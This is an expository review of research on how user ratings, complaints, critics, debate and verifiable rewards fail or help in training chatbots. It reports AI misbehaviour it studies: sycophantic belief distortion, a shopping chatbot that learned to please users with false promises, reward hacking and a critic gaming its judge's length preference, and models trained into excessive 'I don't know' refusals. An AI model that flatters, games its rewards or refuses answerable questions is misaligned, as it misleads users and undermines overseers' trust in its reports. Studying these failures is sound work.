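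Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are useful and that automatic scoring hid the benefit. To test this on answers with known errors, they took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, mainly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each answer in four ways. It swapped a cause with its effect, left out an essential detail, replaced a name or number with a wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. One damaged answer omitted the last few words of a command for deleting inactive accounts from a database, so the command would have deleted every account.

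Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a complaint that a user might type about each error. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the damaged answers with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the error. In a separate test, it picked the better of the two revisions. The researchers repeated all this with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

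| Errors and revising model | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real chats, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real chats, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(For the smaller model on planted errors, the paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its tables, 43% and 78%.)

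The last column covers only the cases where the revision based on the complaint fixed the fault and the other revision didn't. The larger model had 215 such cases in real chats, and in 63% of them the judge preferred the answer that still had the fault. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that the complaints had made the answers worse.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made with a complaint changed the content more often, and the style less often, than revisions made without one. They also found that a model is more likely to misjudge errors it can't fix alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it picked the fixed answer 88% of the time if it could fix the same error unaided, and 72% if it needed the complaint. Users' complaints may therefore be most valuable for errors that automatic judges are also likely to miss.

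The results from real chats are less reliable than those from planted errors. With real complaints, the automatic check could only test whether a revision did what the user wanted, which clearly favors a model that has read the complaint. If the user was mistaken, doing what they wanted could even add an error. The check also agreed poorly with people on a sample of real chats, scoring 0.24 out of 1 after correction for chance, compared with 0.81 on planted errors. The judge may have been right in some of the cases where it seemed to choose the faulty answer.

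The tests with planted errors show that an accurate complaint helps a model fix a mistake and that an LLM judge can miss the improvement. This casts some doubt on Liu and colleagues' results, which relied on a reward model and an LLM judge. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers without training them, so they have not shown that training on complaints would help on harder questions.

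They also had to discard many real complaints, because Gemini 3 Flash judged only 48% of them relevant to other people asking the same question. The rest were about personal wishes, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Acting on that complaint would improve the answer for this user but not for most others.

More specific complaints helped more. For the smaller model, a complaint that included the correction raised the share of fixed errors by 32 percentage points, compared with 17 for one that only described the problem and 10 for one that just said the answer was wrong. The larger model gained only about 3 points from being told that it was wrong, and did slightly worse on answers with cause and effect reversed. A thumbs down shows a developer at most that the answer was wrong.

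### What silence means

Every planted error came with a complaint, because the model that wrote the complaint had also made the error. Real users have to notice an error before they can complain about it. If only one user in five did, and the smaller model revised every answer whether or not the user complained, it would fix about 55% of the errors (0.2 × 81% + 0.8 × 49%). That is 6 points more than with no complaints at all, compared with a gain of 32 points when every error gets a complaint. The gain would be even smaller if some users noticed errors but didn't report them.

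In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to label 100,000 WildChat conversations. According to these labels, something had gone wrong in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of these failures, the user gave no sign of a problem. Another 12% of the failures were visible, and 9% were mixed.

These failures include misunderstood requests, so the 12% does not measure how often users detect factual errors. Many users also sent only one message, so they never reacted to the answer. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures with no sign from the user fell to 50%.

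In a further test, newer models answered 2,000 of the same opening messages. Failures fell from 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. Their invisibility is weak evidence about today's users, because no users read the new answers or had a chance to complain about them.

In the most common pattern that Potts and Sudhof found, the user stopped replying. The developer can't tell from this silence whether the user believed a false answer, noticed an error and left, or got a correct answer and had nothing to add.

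Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that users complain about 12% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. If a user complains, the chance that the answer is wrong rises from 10% to 40%. If the user says nothing, it falls only to about 9%. A developer who treated every answer without a complaint as correct would add 88% of the wrong answers to the training data.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are even rarer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined a chat tool for software developers and found that users rated about 0.6% of turns, and only 2% of conversations contained any rating.

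### Good ratings for false beliefs

Even when users rate a conversation, they may approve of one that misled them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's theory that people were spying on them. In others, it declared a user's partner "toxic" or wrote a personal message for the user to send word for word.

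The most severe cases were rare. Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. The share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, whether of beliefs, values or actions.

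Ratings were lower when there were signs that some kinds of harm had already happened. The share of thumbs up was well below 79.8% when users appeared to have adopted value judgements that weren't their own, or to have acted against their values on Claude's advice. But it was still above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

We would expect this if people can't report errors they haven't noticed. Someone who loses a friend after sending a message Claude wrote has a reason to think the advice was bad, but a person who has come to believe a false theory thinks Claude was right and may be grateful.

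The low ratings after harmful actions are partly a result of how the researchers defined those cases. They instructed the model that labelled the conversations to look for users who regretted following the AI, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. Users with false beliefs still gave good ratings, which is more informative.

It is less clear how far this applies to everyday factual errors. The researchers' filter excluded ordinary factual and how-to questions, so it would probably have excluded Marta's. Most of the distorted beliefs came from Claude agreeing too readily with users, and outright invention was rare, so these cases resemble the GPT-4o episode more than a wrong canning recipe. The study also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic adds that people who give ratings may not be typical, and that they tend to rate unusually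 good or bad conversations.

High ratings for risky conversations don't necessarily lead to a riskier model. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 invented conversations designed to draw risky replies from Claude, and had the reward model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. The chosen replies were about as risky as Claude's ordinary ones, so the reward model neither strongly favoured risky replies nor discouraged them.

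### When the outcome is visible

Feedback should be more accurate when users can see what happened after they followed an answer. The result has to appear before they give their feedback, and they have to recognise it as bad and connect it with the answer.

Code often meets these conditions. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a voting site where people can run two chatbots' programs before choosing between them. In one example, two photo gallery programs both look reasonable as text, but running them shows that one gallery is clearly better. The researchers collected 4,731 votes from conversations in which people had run the code. Most LLM judges also agreed with the votes more often when they could see what the programs produced.

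That shows that running code gives a judge useful information, but not how much more accurate it makes people's votes. Measuring the gain would have required votes on the same programs from people who hadn't run them, and an independent test of which programs were correct.

Running a program also doesn't reveal every fault. Users can easily spot a blank page but may miss a wrong figure in a tax calculation. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues could run their own tests but still approved 48% of the wrong programs from the trained model.

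Users seem to report more problems with code. Potts and Sudhof found that, among the ten most common subjects in WildChat, visible failures were most over-represented in software development. They suggest this is because code is easy to check and because many of the people who ask about it are experts. The data can't show which reason matters more.

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues tests the effect of seeing the outcome more directly, because the same people rated a chatbot before and after they learned whether their purchase met their needs. The researchers also scored each decision, giving 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $500 when a suitable product cost $400 would score 0.8.

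Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored −0.16 on average, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Customers of the chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome scored 0.43.

People's immediate ratings of the second chatbot, which was mostly truthful, were reliably correlated with how good their purchases were, but their ratings of the first, which had learned to please users, were not and so carried little or no information about the outcome. A developer who finds early on that ratings match results can't assume they still will after training on those ratings.

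Even feedback given after the outcome can miss mistakes. In the experiment, people who bought nothing learned no more about the products, so if a chatbot wrongly told a customer that no product was suitable, she would never find out. The same is true of many real decisions, because people rarely see what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can be dangerous. Liang and colleagues therefore had the language model that played the customer also simulate the result of each purchase. They argue that this helps even if the simulation is imperfect, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by making false promises.

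That removes the reward for persuasion, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge. In the shop, a table of product features determined whether a purchase was suitable. With Marta's beans, the simulator would need to account for the fact that botulism spores survive boiling. If it didn't, it would describe a family enjoying the beans all winter, and the dangerous recipe would get a high rating.

Real outcomes might not help Marta much either. One bad jar could kill her, but many jars will happen to contain no toxin, and every safe meal would make the recipe look more trustworthy. If she fell ill months later, she might not connect the illness with the chatbot's answer. For rare or delayed harm, a developer would have to combine reports from many users, most of whom would report that everything went well.

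### When the user knows the subject

A user who knows the subject can spot errors without waiting for the outcome, though the evidence for this is fairly indirect. In Wu and Aji's study, experts penalised factual errors more than crowd workers did, but the experts weren't specialists in the topics.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) comes closer to testing users in their own field. People uploaded research papers to a website and could like or dislike the critical comments Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about the papers. Many of them had presumably written the papers or knew the subject well. Of the comments they disliked, 71% were mistaken, were trivial or contained unreasonable requests.

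So most of the dislikes pointed to a real weakness in the comment, although a trivial comment can still be true. Authors have a motive to dislike correct criticism, which may account for some of the other 29% of dislikes. But the study did not measure how many bad comments users failed to mark. They voted on only 690 of the 27,587 comments they saw (2.5%), and 283 of those votes were dislikes.

People who are skilled at using chatbots make more problems visible. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had an AI model rate users' skill in about 27,000 WildChat conversations. In their main analysis, something went wrong in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations, and 59% of those failures were visible. For the least skilled users, the figures were 24% and 12%. This is about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations for the most skilled group and 3 for the least skilled.

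Skilled users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. The difference in visibility is also somewhat circular, because the model counted questioning and refining an answer as signs of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of low skill, so the users it rated as skilled would naturally show more disagreement. Potts and Sudhof also did not measure knowledge of a subject, and someone could be very good at prompting ChatGPT but know nothing about canning.

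The gap still matters to a developer who decides what to fix by counting complaints. If 100 skilled users and 100 unskilled users each have one conversation, nearly all the visible failures will come from the skilled users, and problems that mainly affect the unskilled users will look rare.

In a better test, which none of these studies ran, researchers would give specialists in the subject and ordinary users the same answers, with known errors, and let both groups respond as they normally would. The researchers could then compare how many errors each group noticed and how many it reported.

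Even if specialists did much better, their feedback would cover only the questions they ask, which would rarely include Marta's.

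## What can developers do when raters cannot see the errors?

Developers can help raters see more of the errors, or they can train on something other than raters' opinions. Help tends to work when it gives raters something they can check themselves, but it often backfires when it gives them another opinion to trust. Automatic checks don't depend on a rater's impression, but they cover only some of the questions people ask. Two simpler fixes have not solved the problem. Separate accuracy scores did not help Wu and Aji's crowd workers, and style control can't supply knowledge that voters lack.

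### Explanations and sources

People might notice bad reasoning if a chatbot explains its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people and a fictitious chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. People then gave their own answer and rated Theta's justification from 1 to 7.

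| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rating of right answers | Rating of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

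An explanation added almost three points to an answer's rating, whether the answer was right or wrong. A developer who trained a reward model on these ratings would teach it to favor explanations but nothing about whether answers are true. When answers had sources, people rated the right ones about half a point higher. But they gave the highest ratings to answers with both explanations and sources, even though they accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw only sources.

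Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When people opened a source under a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. This difference may simply be because careful people click more. Although the linked pages tended to be accurate and relevant, people who opened them still got the question wrong more often than not.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, for example, Theta said yes, but its population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent put the share at just under half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. A developer could highlight such contradictions for raters. However, with only three contradictory explanations,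 the difference in acceptance may come from those particular questions. Contradictions may also become rarer with training, since Wen and colleagues' model learned to argue more consistently for its wrong answers.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had already measured how much harm a wrong explanation can do. They asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some workers got no help. Others got an explanation from ChatGPT, passages from Wikipedia, both, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. When ChatGPT gave a single explanation, its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged a claim correctly.

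| Help | When ChatGPT's explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

A wrong explanation left people worse off than no help at all. Showing them explanations for both sides removed this harm but also much of the benefit, similar to what Recchia and colleagues later found with GPT-4's arguments. ChatGPT could produce convincing arguments for the wrong side. To support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, its explanation repeated that he ranks third for career wins, when he ranks fifth. Only 16 people received each kind of help, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

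On average, people were about as accurate with an explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. If people's habits stayed the same, explanations would give higher overall accuracy than passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore choose explanations for any model above that level, although people who read them catch fewer of the model's mistakes than people who read the passages.

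### Warnings, buttons and shorter answers

In the Penn State experiment with a fake health assistant, the researchers also compared ways of prompting people to check. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a second could press a button to check the evidence, a third had to press it before continuing, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. According to McVerry, the icon alone was not enough, and trust fell only among people who pressed the button. Those who checked were also less likely to accept the false claims.

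Some of these people had to check, but the others chose to press the button and may have been more suspicious from the start. A developer who copied the idea would also need a reliable fact-check. Developers can easily require paid annotators to check, but ordinary users might stop voting if every vote required it.

Developers can also change the answers themselves. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), by the team behind the statistics chatbot that made planted errors, tested two new designs. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to use other resources more. This fits the difference between errors that readers can catch by thinking and errors they can catch only by looking something up.

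The other chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The same warning on every answer doesn't help people decide which ones to doubt, and the researchers conclude that the signal needs to be more credible. They also warn that learners who stop using a chatbot need another way to stay engaged.

### A fact-checking assistant for paid raters

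In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested ways to help the people whose judgements a developer might train on. They asked paid raters to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. They also built an AI rater that searched the web, collected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

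Since the AI was more accurate overall, the researchers gave people only the 280 sentences on which it was least confident. On those, the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the people's verdict on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of showing the AI's work to the people judging the difficult sentences. Only showing the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning and verdict, reliably improved on no help, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with this evidence did better than those without it (79.3% against 71.3%), and when it was wrong they did no worse (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but it also led people to repeat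 the AI's mistakes.

With evidence and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy, which means it misjudged about 167 of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 236 for the AI alone. The AI had made about 125 of those 167 mistakes confidently, so the system never passed those sentences to a person, and more help for raters could not have fixed them.

Part of the final gain may also have come from practice. The raters who saw the evidence came from the same pool as the earlier unaided raters, and some had already done the task. In a later round, unaided raters reached 82.7% accuracy individually on the full set, and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working unaided. Developers would therefore have to keep testing whether the assistant still helps raters.

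In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for the same benefit across a wider range of tasks, such as spotting deception, unsafe plans and false statements. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items and took the most common answer of three raters for each. Unaided, people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they often failed on different items. Always choosing the correct answer when either was right would raise accuracy to 78.0%.

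In one form of help, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it, so raters corrected about 280 of Sonnet's errors instead of about 500. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another.

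A different form of help used Gemini to divide each task into parts and was supposed to leave the uncertain ones to the person. On one set of questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work. Accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. They also tried many rules that used signals such as confidence to choose between the person's answer and the model's. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below simply using the better of the two.

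### Critics that look for mistakes

Raters may miss errors that they would recognise if someone pointed them out. Developers can give raters an AI critic, a second model that reads an answer and comments on its faults. The rater then decides which comments are right.

OpenAI trained such a critic, called CriticGPT, mainly on computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the code, which was easier because they knew where the bug was. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the critic.

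CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each example. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more trivial problems and more bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who used its comments wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

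Critiques that found more real bugs usually also reported more false ones, because longer critiques are more likely to contain both. The researchers could adjust this balance by making the critiques longer or shorter, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who reviewed the answer with the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This suggests annotators had missed real faults. But the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a false alarm.

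McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the improved judgements. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, and warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. More data would not remove those biases, just as it would not remove errors that raters share.

A critic is least trustworthy when the rater can't tell a true criticism from a false one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how well language models persuaded people of true and false claims. The models were equally persuasive either way when people were unsure of the answer, but had less success arguing for a falsehood when people were already confident in the truth. However, people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. If a critic told Marta that the correct recipe was needlessly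 complicated and boiling was enough, she would have little reason to disbelieve it.

### Debate

Developers can have two models debate, each arguing for a different answer and responding to the other's criticism, before a judge picks an answer. Researchers at OpenAI proposed this in 2018, hoping that lies would be easier to expose than to defend.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds, and the system marked which quotations came from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, and 60% with no help.

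When a language model was the judge, making the debating models more persuasive improved its accuracy, while making a single model adviser more persuasive reduced it. An ordinary chatbot is closer to the single adviser, because nobody argues against its answer.

The verified quotations make the judges' task easier than Marta's. A judge who sees a quotation knows the sentence is in the story and only has to decide what it implies. Marta would need a similar fact she could trust, such as a line from official canning guidance. The researchers also trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who did best in a test phase, so ordinary voters might do worse.

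Newer results without such hidden texts are more modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. The experiments had 507 participants in total. Accuracy went from 41.3% to 57.6% for judges who read a debate, and from 51.3% to 48.8% for those who talked to a single adviser.

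The 16-point rise looks better than the final accuracy. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The judges started below 50% because the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers with true and false beliefs about each topic. Debate may therefore have done more to weaken false beliefs than to show people what was true. Combining several judges' votes raised the final accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more.

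Replacing the human judges with weaker language models gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that language models can also fail to prefer a corrected answer, so developers can't assume that an automatic judge will make good use of a debate.

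These experiments tested judges but did not train a model on their verdicts. Google DeepMind trained one this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters. One model played two roles, first writing a solution to a mathematics problem and then criticising it. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, the writer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

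Without a critic, the writer soon began reward hacking, meaning that its reward from the judge kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% rather than 72.6%, and then held steady for much longer. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap. The steadiness is probably more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

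In early trials, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer criticisms, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but a critic with so little room may be unable to explain a complicated mistake. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in some way. No model in the experiment had to persuade a person, so the experiment did not test whether debate training would also make models more honest with human judges.

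### Answers that a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace raters with a program that compares the model's final answer with a stored one or runs tests on its code. Kenton and colleagues' 77.3% came from training of this kind, which researchers call reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

A check catches errors only in what it covers. If it compares only final answers, a model that reaches the right number by a faulty argument gets full credit. Code that passes a few easy tests may still be wrong, as it often was in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. Success on the training questions also doesn't fully carry over to new ones. Kenton and colleagues found a larger gap between training and new questions with stored answers than with an AI judge.

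Many tasks have no stored answer. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and decisions that involve weighing values. For these, a developer still needs a person's judgement or a model trained to imitate it.

Advice like Marta's falls somewhere in between. A program can't test canning advice directly, but a developer could have a model look up official guidance and compare the two. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a pass-or-fail reward based on retrieved documents. Before training, the model rarely declined to answer, even when it was wrong. Afterwards, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA. The number of right answers fell by less than 15%, and most of the questions it declined were ones it would otherwise have got wrong.

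A source check works for claims that a reliable document confirms or contradicts. It is less useful for recent events, questions on which sources disagree, or advice that depends on details about the user. The checker can also be wrong. Jain and colleagues' AI rater, which searched the web and quoted what it found, misjudged about one sentence in eight. If a developer used this rater's judgments to reward a chatbot, the chatbot could learn to write the kinds of false sentences that the rater tends to mark as correct.

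### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training on right and wrong answers can encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a model with even a 10% chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know," but a fair answer containing a false statement might still have scored higher.

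The paper proposes giving one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Here t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point and the model should answer if it is more likely right than wrong. With t at 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would expect to lose one point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9) and should decline. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives the penalty as two points, but its own formula gives three.)

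Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution varies. A wrong guess in a pub quiz does little harm, but a wrong canning time can kill someone. If the instructions give no threshold, whether a cautious model or a bold one scores better may depend on the penalty for wrong answers.

This is a proposal for scoring tests, but other researchers have trained models with similar rewards. A common training method has the model write several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *TruthRL* (2025) explains why this method discourages honesty when answers are scored only as right or wrong. "I don't know" and a false answer get the same reward, so the model doesn't learn to prefer admitting ignorance. In the experiments, this scoring quickly reduced "I don't know" answers almost to zero. The model kept giving them when a right answer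 earned 1, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −1.

Too much reward for declining teaches a model to decline too often. Suppose a model early in training gets 30% of a set of questions right. Under the 1, 0, −1 scheme, answering earns an average of −0.4 (0.3 − 0.7) and declining earns zero, so the model learns to decline. *KARL* (2026) found that this can become permanent. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all get the same reward, so the model stops learning, even on questions it could have learned to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

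*Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically and favours having the model report its confidence. The model earns a reward for being right and loses points equal to the squared gap between its confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer loses 0.81 points if given with 90% confidence and 0.04 if given with 20%. The reward for being right must carry more weight than the penalty. Otherwise, on a hard question, the model could score best by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which would incur no penalty.

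All these schemes need questions with known answers, at least during training, and they only help when the model is uncertain about its wrong answers. If a chatbot has high confidence that boiling makes beans safe, it will say so under any threshold below that confidence. Human feedback can also work against these schemes, because annotators in Hosking and colleagues' study rated refusals much lower. A developer who rewards "I don't know" on test questions and then trains on ordinary votes may undo some of the benefit.

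### What developers say about users' ratings

The passage on paid annotators in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 doesn't describe how the company uses ratings from its customers.

Google DeepMind researchers have written mostly about helping raters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes showing them model-written criticisms and combining their labels with those of AI raters. It also warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues add that human judgements currently help train and evaluate AI raters, so people's mistakes can still affect a model that no person rates directly. Neither document sets a policy on ratings from Gemini's users.

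OpenAI has said that it trains on ChatGPT users' ratings. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to block a release over hallucination or deception even if user trials look good. That limits how far users' approval can influence a release, but the promise doesn't cover how much weight their ratings should have in training.
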